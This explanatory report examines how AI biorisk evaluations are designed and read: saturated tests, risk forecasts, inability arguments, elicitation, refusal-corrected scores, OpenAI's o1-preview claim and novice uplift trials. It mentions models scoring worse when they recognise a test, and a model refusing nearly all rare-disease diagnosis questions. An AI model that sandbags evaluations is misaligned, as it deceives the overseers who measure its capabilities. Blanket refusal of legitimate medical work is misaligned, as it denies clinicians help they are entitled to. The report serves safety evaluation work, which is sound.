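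A test is *saturated* when the best models score too close to the highest achievable mark for the test to distinguish between them. Ho and Berg judged LAB-Bench and WMDP largely saturated by June 2025. If a new model scores no higher than the last on a saturated test, that is only weak evidence that it is no more capable.

A model can outscore human experts on a test and still have room to improve. Anthropic described the VCT as saturated because Claude Opus 4 had exceeded the expert baseline, but Ho and Berg think this was probably a mistake. The best score at the time was o3's 43.8%. For that to be the ceiling, more than half of the questions would have to be faulty, which they considered implausible because the questions had been extensively reviewed. Later models have scored about 61%, so the ceiling was higher than 43.8%.

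A test's ceiling is rarely 100%. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that knows the subject perfectly will score about 95%. Reviewers can estimate the ceiling by asking new experts to recheck the questions that every leading model gets wrong. If the experts agree with the models' answers on most of them, models have less room to improve on the test than their scores suggest.

### From a capability to a level of risk

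Human baselines and thresholds don't show how much more likely an attack has become. With no AI-enabled attacks to count, researchers have to rely on judgement, such as forecasters' estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people.

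The median expert put the chance at 0.3%. The institute then asked what the chance would be if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT, and the median rose to 1.5%. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but o3 had reached it by April 2025, according to tests the institute ran with SecureBio.

It does not follow that the risk had become 1.5%. The survey's weakest assumption is that experts can judge how much a model's success on a written test would help people carry out real attacks. A later survey gave some evidence on this. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the result of the Active Site trial before its publication. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with AI models would complete the core laboratory tasks, but only 5.2% did. The median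 forecast among virologists, who might seem the best judges, was 40%.

After learning the result, many of the forecasters lowered their estimates of the risk of a major outbreak. Among the 65 who answered both times, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The small change is reasonable, because the trial covered only some of the steps towards an attack and used models from mid-2025.

These forecasters gave their starting figure of 0.3% after o3 had matched the virologists, yet it was the same as the earlier survey's baseline and well below 1.5%. The two surveys had different participants and slightly different definitions of an outbreak, and some forecasters may not have known about o3's result. Even so, the figure suggests that people did not treat the VCT result as a fivefold increase in risk once it had happened. One possible reason is that a forecast about AI reaching expert level years early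 also reflects whatever else the forecaster imagines in a world of such rapid progress. The middle half of the forecasts spanned a 200-fold range, from 0.005% to 1%.

Righetti instead multiplies the six quantities in the GovAI threat model. The table shows this calculation for science and engineering graduates, in rounded figures. In the second column, AI can coach people through both the laboratory work and planning an attack.

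| Quantity | Today | With AI coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates with enough money to try | 20 million | 20 million |
| Share who could make a virus in a laboratory | 1% | 11% |
| Share of those who would overcome practical obstacles outside it | 26% | 26% |
| Share of those who would try in a given year | 0.03 per million | 0.06 per million |
| Chance that an attack causes an epidemic | 20% | 20% |
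| Annual chance of an epidemic caused by a graduate | 0.03% | 0.7% |

With people who have doctorates in wet-lab biology and people without a science degree also included, Righetti estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1%. Multiplying by the sixth quantity, the number of deaths if an epidemic takes off, gives a rise in expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Righetti puts the cost of the extra deaths at about $100 billion a year and considers this enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. To set a threshold, a developer could run the calculation backwards, choosing how much added risk to accept and working out what capability would produce it.

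The weakest figure in the table is the share of capable people who would try. Righetti lists radicalisation rates among the quantities with the poorest evidence, along with whether a virus would be viable, and suggests security agencies may hold better data. The scenario assumes that graduates would become twice as willing to try once they knew AI could help. Without that assumption, their contribution would be about 0.34% instead of 0.7%. If willingness did not rise among people without science degrees either, the total would be roughly 0.7% instead of 1%. Much of the estimated increase in risk therefore comes from a guess about motivation, which no test of a model can check.

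Righetti's results are broadly similar to the Forecasting Research Institute's, but the two are not independent, because Righetti used answers from the institute's survey to estimate some of the quantities. The 11 people who reviewed Righetti's figures had also seen them in a draft before giving their own, which may have drawn their estimates closer to Righetti's. Righetti's 90% range for the annual chance of an epidemic with AI coaching is also wide, from 0.15% to almost 13%.

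The calculation also doesn't take a VCT score as an input. Righetti's laboratory threshold is met when, in a trial, AI enables an extra 10% of graduates to complete the work over three months. To use the table for a model that scored 52% on the VCT, a reviewer would first have to estimate how many more graduates could make a virus with that model's help.

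## When a low score shows that a model cannot help

Developers who want to show that a model doesn't need special safeguards usually point to tests that it failed. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on justifying the safety of advanced AI, calls this an "inability argument": the system is too weak to be dangerous, even with every restriction removed. The argument holds only if the test is easier than the harmful task, the model clearly fails it, and the testing brought out the model's full abilities.

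### Why the test has to be the easier task

Failing to steer around an empty car park shows that a learner can't drive across a city. Failing to reverse a lorry doesn't show this, because she may still drive a car well.

Easy tests are better for showing that a model lacks a dangerous skill than for showing that it has one. *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives an invented example of a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which science undergraduates score 60%. A model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert-level troubleshooting skill. A higher score is only minor evidence that the model has that skill, and the developer would need to test further.

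The difficulty of the test can matter a great deal. Suppose a reviewer starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that a model could help a novice. On an easy test, perhaps 5% of models that could help would fail, compared with 90% of those that couldn't. If the model fails, the chance that it could help becomes:

(0.20 × 0.05) ÷ (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.90) = 0.014

This result lowers the chance that the model can help from 20% to 1.4%. If the test were so hard that half of the models that can help would fail it, along with nearly all of those that can't, the same result would lower the chance only to about 11%.

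A model clearly fails a test when its score is below the threshold by more than the score's margin of error. The developer should also say in advance what result would prove its conclusion wrong. Reed and colleagues found no such statement in the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Why false reassurance costs more than a false alarm

If a developer wrongly concludes that a model is dangerous, it adds unnecessary safeguards, which can be a real loss to doctors and scientists. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused 17% of the questions on a medical exam and over 99% of those on a test of diagnosing rare diseases. But wrongly concluding that a model is harmless could result in an epidemic. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* calls this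 imbalance catastrophic.

The imbalance determines how sure a developer has to be. If a false reassurance would cost 100 times as much as a false alarm, leaving out the safeguards is the cheaper choice only when the chance *p* that the model is dangerous satisfies:

*p* × 100 < (1 − *p*) × 1

That requires *p* to be below about 1%, so even the 1.4% that remains after the model fails the easy test would be too high. If the ratio were 20 to 1, the limit would be just under 5%, and failing the easy test would be enough to rule out the capability. No one knows the true ratio, but a developer that rules out a capability is assuming one, and a reviewer can ask which ratio it assumed.

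The developer therefore has to show that the model can't help, and a lack of evidence that it can help is not enough. A reviewer can reject the developer's claim by finding a plausible way the test could have missed the capability, and doesn't have to show that the model is dangerous.

### Whether the testers saw the model at its best

The reviewer should first check exactly which version of the model was tested, because testers often work on one that is still in training. The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) covers o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's first models trained to reason at length before answering. A near-final version scored 73% on the troubleshooting test ProtocolQA, and the final version scored 81%. On high-school-level hacking challenges, the score rose from 27% to 43%. If testers had ruled out a capability based on the earlier version, their conclusion could have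 been out of date by the time of release.

Some products also pass certain questions to another model, so a test may measure a mixture of the two. Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5 describes handing blocked questions to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Okonkwo and colleagues found no sign of a handover in the 1,945 questions the system refused, since every response named Fable 5 as the model.

Whether a model succeeds at a task can depend on which tools it has. One of OpenAI's tasks was to order DNA online, as a laboratory assistant might. The small model o1-mini succeeded 100% of the time with a web-browsing tool from an outside company and 0% without it. When the task was to look up a genetic sequence, o1-preview succeeded without the browsing tool and failed with it. Testers therefore need to try several set-ups before they attribute a failure to the model.

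**The number of attempts** and the way testers combine them also affect the score. For its multiple-choice biology tests, OpenAI took the most common answer from 32 attempts, which removes occasional successes as well as occasional mistakes. If a model gives the right answer in 20% of its attempts and the same wrong answer in the rest, it will almost certainly score zero on that question. But someone who asked it five times would have a 67% chance of seeing the right answer at least once (1 − 0.8⁵). A novice might not recognise it, but could perhaps try each suggestion in turn.

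**Reasoning effort** is how much computation a model may use before it answers. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for catastrophic risks, had less than a week to test o1-preview. In a basic set-up, the model did worse than the best public models at long computer tasks, but modest changes brought it level with them. METR thought that more computation or a little extra training would improve it further, and said it could not confidently set an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR's tests did not cover biology, but OpenAI's biology testers faced the same problem with the same model.

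Safeguards can hide a capability, so testers also need a version without them. However, removing a model's refusals can damage its abilities. On ProtocolQA, o1-mini scored 64% before safety training and 68% after. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends testing both versions, and a rule-out depends on the higher score.

A person working with the model may do much better than the model alone. OpenAI reported that novices scored 20–30% on a set of long biology questions with only the internet, and 50–70% with GPT-4o. In a later report, GPT-4o alone scored about 0% on what seem to be the same questions. Righetti, who compiled these figures for the blog Planned Obsolescence, warns that OpenAI may have changed the questions or the marking between the two reports. If it didn't, a test of the model alone would have missed all of the improvement in novices' scores.

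A model may also perform worse when it recognises that it is taking a test, a problem that SecureBio says nobody has conclusively solved.

Testers can always try another prompt or tool, so they need a rule for when to stop. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which deals with hacking, suggests that they continue until no known method would predictably bring a large improvement. It allows less effort when the threat model involves unsophisticated attackers. That seems risky for a model that will be available for years, because novices can use tools that experts build later. For example, several months after GPT-4 Turbo was released, a Google team gave it specialised debugging tools and raised its scores on a hacking test from about 5–25% to 75–100%, depending on the task.

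A developer can allow for such improvements by forecasting them. According to Righetti, Anthropic's Claude 3 did not trigger any of the company's hard tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but Anthropic gave a 30% chance that it would trigger at least one within three months. *Safety Cases* sets a stricter standard, requiring the model to fail even after fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) and to remain incapable for as long as it is in use. Fine-tuning is especially relevant to models that anyone can download and retrain.

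Outsiders can rarely check all this from a published report. None of the three reports that Reed and colleagues examined gave full details of elicitation. In its own reports, SecureBio lists the configurations it could use for each test and notes when it thinks its access was insufficient.

### When a model refuses to answer

Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and gets 36 of the other 60 right. Its raw score, which counts refusals as wrong answers, is 36%. Its refusal-corrected score leaves them out:

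36 ÷ (100 − 40) = 60%

The corrected score assumes that the model would have done as well on the questions it refused as on those it answered. Its true score could be anywhere from 36%, if it would have got all the refused questions wrong, to (36 + 40) ÷ 100, or 76%, if it would have got them all right, before allowing for sampling error. With a rule-out threshold of 50%, the raw score of 36% would wrongly appear to rule out the capability. The capability can be safely ruled out only if the top of the range is below the threshold.

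Other models' answers can help to show whether the refused questions were harder or easier than the rest. On the medical exam, Fable 5 had the lowest raw score of four models, 79.7%, but the highest corrected score, 96.6%. It refused 222 questions and got 36 wrong. The other three models all answered the same 215 of those 258 questions correctly. Even if those 215 included all 36 that Fable 5 got wrong, at least 179 were questions it had refused. Fable 5 would probably have got most of those right too, so its corrected score is much closer to its real ability than its raw score is.

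However, about 92% of the refusals were in the basic-science part of the exam, which made up only 45% of the questions that Fable 5 answered. On a test of dangerous capabilities, a model is likely to refuse the most hazardous questions, which are the ones the reviewer most needs answered. A corrected score could then measure the model's ability on the harmless part of the test.

Correction stops being useful when a model refuses nearly everything. Fable 5 refused 1,115 of the 1,122 rare-disease questions, leaving only six answers that Okonkwo and colleagues could score. When they reworded the prompt, it answered 104 of the refused questions and ranked the right disease first in 39% of them. The other models ranked it first in 21–28% of the full test. The researchers warn against concluding that Fable 5 did better than the others, because the set of 104 questions depended on which ones it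 had refused.

*ABC-Bench* reports corrected scores and marks them as low-confidence when a model refused at least half of the attempts, with a stronger warning at 90%. The invented model above refused only 40%, so its score would carry no warning, even though its possible range is 40 points wide. Publishing the range with every corrected score would be more informative. Testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse, as SecureBio did with GPT-5.5, would be better still.

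### OpenAI's claim about o1-preview

In September 2024, OpenAI concluded that its o1 models did not enable non-experts to create biological threats, because doing so takes "hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace". It rated their biological risk "medium", meaning that they could help experts reproduce a known threat. Under its rules at the time, OpenAI could release a medium-rated model without extra safeguards. It would have needed them to release a model rated "high", meaning one that enabled anyone with basic training to create such a threat.

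When OpenAI released o1-preview, it was still developing laboratory tests with Los Alamos National Laboratory and in the meantime used three multiple-choice tests as an early indicator of laboratory skill. In the review published on Planned Obsolescence the following month, Righetti asked whether each test was clearly easier than helping a novice, and whether o1-preview had clearly failed it.

| Test | o1-preview | Human experts | Clearly easier than helping a novice? | Clear failure? |
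|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 81% (final version) | About 79%, with internet access | Probably | No |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 69% before safety training, 67% after | Not reported | Unclear | Unknown |
| Cloning Scenarios | 39% before safety training, 36% after | 60%, with specialist software | Probably not | Only without the experts' software |

ProtocolQA, which asks models to correct errors planted in laboratory protocols, was the most suitable of the three for ruling out dangerous capabilities. Righetti considered it fairly easy compared with real laboratory work, so a clear failure would have been solid evidence that o1-preview couldn't help. But the model's score was two points from the experts', a difference too small to mean much when the margin of error on 108 questions is about 7 points. OpenAI did not mention the experts' score, although the test's developers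 had published it. It was also unclear whether o1-preview could search the internet, as the experts could.

Righetti also found a result that OpenAI had not reported. On BioLP-bench, another test of laboratory protocols, o1-preview scored 36%, compared with 17% for GPT-4o and an estimated 38% for experts.

**The tacit-knowledge test** came from Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy with experience of dangerous biological agents. It asked about details that people usually learn only by working in the field or trying a protocol themselves. OpenAI published no sample questions, so outsiders could not judge how hard the test was, and without a human score for comparison they could not tell whether a score of 69% was a failure.

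Righetti points out that only 74% of the questions in one well-known science test had uncontroversially correct answers, and only 43% of the virology questions in another were free of errors. If Gryphon's test had similar flaws, experts might not have scored much higher than the model's 69%. All these model scores came from the near-final version, and OpenAI did not publish the corresponding scores for the final version, which scored eight points higher than the near-final one on ProtocolQA.

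Cloning Scenarios was the only test with a clear gap between o1-preview and the experts. Its questions are about joining and copying pieces of DNA in several steps, and each typically takes an expert 10 to 60 minutes. Before safety training, o1-preview answered 13 of the 33 questions correctly, or 39%. With so few questions, the margin of error is about 17 points, so the top of the model's range is 56%, just below the experts' 60%.

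Righetti wondered whether the measurement was faulty, because four of the five model versions had the same score. In the footnote raising this concern, Righetti wrote that the test had 41 questions, but OpenAI reported 33. With 33 questions, scores can only change in steps of about three percentage points, so identical scores are less suspicious than they look.

The experts also had specialist DNA software, which o1-preview did not, and they could split each problem into smaller ones. A novice might have guided the model through the same steps. Some older models, including an early Claude 3.5 at about 50%, appeared to do better, which suggests that o1-preview's score could rise.

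More importantly, failing Cloning Scenarios is weak evidence of safety. FutureHouse built the test to find out whether models could assist professional researchers, and some biological threats involve no cloning. A model could fail it and still be good at helping people troubleshoot. OpenAI's only clear failure was therefore on the test least suited to showing that a model cannot help.

### What can be said for OpenAI

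Righetti could check the claim only because OpenAI had published so much, and credited the company for doing so. Other companies disclosed much less about their methods, which protected them from this kind of criticism.

Some of the objections also proved weaker than they first seemed. A month after OpenAI's report, the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, gave o1-preview and other models tools that included DNA software. The tools improved the models' results on another biology task but had "no clear effect" on the cloning questions. Better tools than these obvious ones might still have helped.

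OpenAI could also argue that its conclusion did not depend on the three tests. If the work requires hands-on skill that novices lack and a chatbot can't supply, they would still be stuck with help from a model that scored perfectly on a written test. The later Active Site trial fits this view, since even newer models gave its novices no significant uplift, but the trial was too small to settle the question.

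But the argument assumes that written advice does little for hands-on work, and some of OpenAI's own results gave reason to doubt that. OpenAI asked biologists to compare answers from a version of o1-preview without safety training with answers written by human experts. They judged the model's answer easier to carry out successfully in a laboratory 74% of the time. However, experts who used the model for a week found that it often invented citations and struggled with very long protocols, and outside scientists noticed that it left out safety warnings.

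OpenAI may well have been right that o1-preview could not meaningfully help novices. Righetti concluded that the tests could not show whether the model met the definition of high risk, and that OpenAI might not know either. That is a fair reading of the evidence. It would have been more accurate for OpenAI to say that it could not tell, but its 2024 rules did not require an inconclusive result to count as high.

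### How OpenAI's position changed from 2025

In June 2025 OpenAI said it expected upcoming models to reach its High threshold in biology. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, told Axios that these would include some successors of o3, though OpenAI still placed o3 itself below the threshold (*OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, 2025). The company said it would be unacceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how strong its safeguards should be.

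OpenAI had also changed its view of laboratory advice. In 2024 it had argued that models could not replace hands-on skill. It now described step-by-step instructions and help with laboratory troubleshooting as risky in the wrong hands, and said its models would withhold that level of detail from the public by default.

OpenAI reversed the burden of proof when it switched on its High safeguards for ChatGPT agent without definitive evidence of danger. Under the same approach, o1-preview's results would have been a reason to add safeguards. The change probably also reflected how much models had improved, so it is not an admission that the 2024 conclusion was wrong.

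OpenAI was already offering GPT-Rosalind, a model built specifically for biological research, when it published *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026). A company that sells a model for its skill in biology can hardly argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had predicted that developers would rely on inability arguments at first and later have to show that dangerous capabilities would not lead to unacceptable harm.

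Rule-outs still matter for smaller models and for higher thresholds, such as the one for novel weapons, which Anthropic concluded Claude Mythos 5.1 had not reached. A test for that threshold is harder to design because it must be easier than work that very few specialists can do, yet hard enough that today's models clearly fail it.

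## Whether test scores predict what people can do with a model

A model can do well on a relevant, well-calibrated test and still be of little use to someone working in a laboratory. Criterion validity is how well test scores predict an outcome outside the test, called the *criterion*.

The most direct way to check a biological test would be to see whether people who use the model manage to make a weapon. Nobody can do that safely, so trials use harmless laboratory tasks that require similar skills. Test scores then have to predict success at the harmless tasks, and success at those has to predict success at the dangerous ones, but trials can check only the first of these predictions.

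Researchers need results for several models with different test scores to find out whether uplift rises with scores, but most trials produce a single result for whichever models the participants used. One trial can still refute a bold claim, such as that any model with above-expert scores will make novices competent in a laboratory.

### Early trials on paper

Most of the early trials asked people for written work. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists nine public evaluations of whether models help people with harmful tasks. It expresses uplift as the ratio of the score of people with a model to the score of people without one. In OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4, 100 participants in groups of 25 worked on research tasks related to creating a biological threat. The ratio was 1.15, which was not statistically significant. In a RAND study from the same period,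 15 teams planned biological attacks, and the ratio was 0.94, also not significant. The models in both studies are now long out of date.

In Anthropic's trials of a virus-reconstruction task, the ratio rose from 1.32 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5. Vaccaro and colleagues could find neither the trials' design nor the number of participants, so an outsider cannot tell whether the last increase is more than noise.

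### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The Active Site trial went much further because its participants had to do the work by hand. Earlier laboratory studies had involved ten people or fewer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Most were undergraduates, and half studied biological sciences, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

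Participants attempted five tasks: measuring liquids accurately, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring a quantity of RNA. The middle three made up the "core sequence", a stand-in for making a virus from its genetic code. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off, so filters on biological content cannot explain the result.

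To limit bias, the team registered its main outcome in advance, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group they came from. After the trial, the team lowered the success threshold for virus production because participants had received too little material to reach the original one, but it made the change before learning who was in which group. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the developers of the models, helped fund the trial and was consulted on its design, but had no authority over it.

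Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). If two more people with models had succeeded, their group would have had the higher completion rate.

The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates was just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was larger (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. This is weaker evidence because the people who kept attending may differ between the groups in ways that randomisation no longer balances.

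Because there were so few completions, Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. They estimated that access to AI would make a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a moderate decrease and a large increase in the chance of success, although they estimated a probability of about 85% that access would help at least somewhat.

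The team's estimate for the whole core sequence was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying 1.42 by itself for each of the three core tasks would wrongly predict that almost three times as many people would finish, because the tasks were not independent. Participants had to grow cells before they could produce a virus.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the results as a positive trend. The team broke the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the group with models for 21 of them. The steps were consecutive, so if a few more people in one group start a task, that group will probably lead at several later steps too. The 21 leads therefore amount to far fewer than 21 separate pieces of evidence, but they do support the modest claim that models helped people get started and get further.

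### Novices at a computer

A second study from February 2026 found a much larger effect on tasks people could do at a desk. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices problems from eight biology tests and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without science backgrounds answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between using AI models and using only the internet. Another 47 people with science backgrounds and programming skills were split between the two conditions and typically did one longer task each.

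Average accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is a ratio of odds, meaning the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Accuracy itself rose about three and a half times. The effect varied a great deal between tests:

| Test | Internet only | With AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | 5.1% | 27.7% |
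| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| ABC-Bench, designing pieces of DNA | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% |

In the Long-Form Virology test, both groups received the scientific paper describing the method they needed. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of the advantage of having a model, which would otherwise have helped people find the paper. If they are right, how much a model helps with such a task depends heavily on whether a novice could find the key document without one. The researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions for the human participants.

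On the VCT, novices with models beat the virologists' average of about 22%. The comparison favors the novices because the virologists had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The written test results also come from only ten people, some of whom may have had experience testing or prompting language models.

The study shows that novices can get many of the right answers out of a model, which is an assumption behind testing the model alone. But it is limited evidence of criterion validity because the outcome was a score on the same tests, and nobody had to carry out an experiment.

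### Whether the laboratory trial was too small

A trial's *statistical power* is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues planned their trial on the assumption that 18.8% of people would complete the tasks without models and 40.4% would with them. At those rates, about 75 people in each group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting the difference. But the tasks were much harder than they expected, and so few people in either group succeeded that the trial could have detected only a very large relative improvement.

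Suppose the true completion rate without models is 6.6% and researchers want to detect an improvement four times in five. Under the usual 5% standard for significance, the gap between the groups has to be about 2.8 times its standard error: 1.96 to count as significant, plus 0.84 to allow for bad luck in the sample. If the true rate with models were 22%, the standard error with 76 people in each group would be:

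√[(0.066 × 0.934 + 0.22 × 0.78) ÷ 76] = 0.055

Multiplying by 2.8 gives 15.5 percentage points, so the completion rate would have had to more than triple, from 6.6% to about 22%, for the trial to detect the increase reliably. Hong and colleagues tested only for an improvement, which lowers the required rate to about 20%, but the exact test they used for small numbers raises it slightly.

The same calculation gives the number of people a trial would need to detect other effects:

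| True completion rate with models | Compared with 6.6% | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 9.2% | 1.4 times | about 1,640 |
| 13.2% | 2 times | about 320 |
| 22% | 3.3 times | about 77 |
| 33% | 5 times | about 32 |

A trial would need more than 3,000 novices to detect a 1.4-fold rise. Making the tasks easier or giving participants more time would be cheaper, because more in both groups would succeed and a smaller relative difference would be detectable.

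Power describes what a trial is likely to detect, judged before it begins. After the trial, the range of effects consistent with the results is more informative. For the difference in completion rates, that range runs from about 10 points worse with models to 7 points better. Its upper end is below the 15 points that the trial could reliably detect because the group with models happened to do slightly worse.

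Whether the trial was too small depends on how much uplift would matter. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest planning for the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, and give a fivefold rise as an example. They recommend a 95% chance of detecting it, because missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm. By that standard, about 53 people in each group would have been enough, and the trial's results rule out a fivefold rise.

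Righetti's threshold for laboratory coaching is an extra 10% of graduates completing the work over three months, which is also outside the range. This is moderately reassuring about the models of mid-2025, although most of the trial's participants were undergraduates, and participants had only eight weeks. The results also do not rule out that models doubled the completion rate.

A developer that wants to use a trial to show safety should state in advance the largest uplift it would accept, and claim success only if the whole plausible range of uplift is below that limit. Statisticians call this an equivalence test, and Vaccaro and colleagues prefer it to reporting "no significant difference". A trial with too few participants can produce that result even when there is real uplift.

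### Why high scores did not carry over to the laboratory

The participants could use OpenAI's o3, which had scored twice the virologists' average on the VCT. One of the trial's co-authors noted in a post published by METR (2026) that o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Yet novices with access to o3 and several similar models completed the core tasks no more often than novices with a search engine.

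The trial's size explains only a little of the gap between the test scores and the trial's result. The trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, but a larger one would be unlikely to have found the dramatic benefit that the test scores led people to expect. The forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed had expected 27% of the group with models to finish. Only 4 of 77 did, so the true rate is probably between 2% and 13%.

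The age of the models is a good reason not to apply the trial's result to models released since. It doesn't explain why the result conflicts with the high test scores, because models of the same generation produced both. A VCT score twice that of the experts had not revealed whatever was missing in 2025.

How the novices used the models probably mattered more. On the VCT, a virologist has already described the failed experiment precisely, including the relevant details, but a novice has to notice those details and know to mention them. In Zhang's study, novices with access to o3 and other models scored 28% on the VCT, while o3 alone scored about 44%. Novices therefore failed to benefit from much of the models' ability even when they only had to pass on an answer.

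In the laboratory, 40% of the participants with models never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of their cells might have helped a model find the problem. They had received four hours of training in using AI. METR notes in its post that a trial measures the model's ability combined with people's ability to use it, and that many participants may be slow to learn how to use AI well. It adds that outside developers could take months to build tools that make a model more useful. Attackers with more practice or better tools might therefore get more out of the same models.

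Some evidence counts against this explanation. Participants who used the models more heavily or uploaded more pictures were not noticeably more successful at growing cells. But people may have asked for more help because they were struggling, which would hide any benefit. Researchers could settle the question by giving randomly chosen participants much more training than the others.

The remaining possibility is that the test misses a bottleneck. Hands-on skill is the obvious candidate, given the dispute over tacit knowledge, but the evidence for it is mixed. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and video can show how to hold an instrument or what healthy cells look like. However, models seemed to help most with growing cells, which experts had expected to be hard because it depends on hands-on skill, and more than half of the people without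 models also managed it.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) describes how SecureBio and RAND went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models and found a different bottleneck. They concentrated on the DNA assembly task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set before doing anything by hand. The choice can be made entirely on a computer, so a good model should have been able to help.

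According to the original analysis, 56 of the 77 people with models had requested the right pieces. Only 12 went on to finish the task, which made it look as though most had failed at the practical work. But many had requested several pieces, right and wrong, and then used the wrong ones. Counting what people used in their last attempt, Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 33 had chosen correctly, and four of those had used an unsuitable method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded:

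12 ÷ 56 = 21%

12 ÷ 29 = 41%

The success rate at the practical stage was therefore up to twice what it had seemed. The rate for novices in general might be lower than 41%, because those who made the right choice may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, 27 of the 44 apparent failures in the laboratory began with a wrong decision that better advice could have prevented. Joe Torres, another author of the trial, earlier told the Hindustan Times that models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

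This changes what the trial implies about newer models, because better advice would have made little difference if people had failed mainly through clumsiness. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. They expect future trials to find more uplift. That is plausible, but no one has yet watched novices follow the better advice. SecureBio also writes many of the tests whose value is in doubt, so it would be worth having another group repeat the classification of the notebooks.

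The evidence suggests that the VCT measured a real ability, but too narrow a one. It tested whether a model could diagnose a well-described virology problem. The novices also needed a model that could make correct design decisions in molecular biology, get the relevant facts from someone who didn't know what was relevant, and make it obvious when its advice was unreliable. Some existing tests cover the design decisions, and o1-preview had done poorly on one of them, Cloning Scenarios, a weakness that a developer looking only at the VCT would have missed.

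No laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published by early November 2026, so the null result comes from older models and may not hold for current ones. A positive result would be more likely to hold for later models. A reader of SecureBio's essay on evidence pointed out that if one model gives people substantial uplift, its more capable successor presumably does too.

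### A hierarchy of evidence

SecureBio ranks evidence about biological risk in four tiers. The lowest tier is theoretical arguments, including expert interviews and lessons from past weapons programmes. The second is tests of models, and the third is trials in which people do real laboratory work. Actual attacks and near-misses would be the strongest evidence, although investigators might still struggle to prove that an attacker could not have succeeded without AI. SecureBio gives demonstrations, such as a striking conversation with a chatbot, no separate tier because they are mainly a way of presenting other evidence.

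A small trial with the wrong participants may reveal less than a good test, even though the trial is in a higher tier. SecureBio warns that people may read a null result as "no risk" when the design could not have detected the risk. Trials also leave out parts of an attack. Active Site's participants did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or avoid attention, and they did each task separately rather than as one continuous project.

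Even a strongly positive trial would not imply an equally large increase in risk. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to suppose that a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. The forecasters associated that result with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, presumably because attackers would still face other obstacles.

Trials are also slow. Active Site needed four people for more than a year, and developers released four leading models while the trial was under way. A developer often has only days or weeks between finishing a model and launching it. A trial doesn't necessarily cost more than creating a test. METR's post puts the trial at $1.9 million, compared with about $0.4 million for creating the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. But an existing test is cheap to run on the next model, whereas a new trial needs new participants.

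METR's post therefore proposes running trials about twice a year and using them to validate the tests that developers run on each model in between. If a trial showed that a model was more dangerous than its test scores suggested, the developer could tighten its safeguards. This only works if the developer can reverse the release, which it cannot do once it has let people download the model.

### Correlates of uplift

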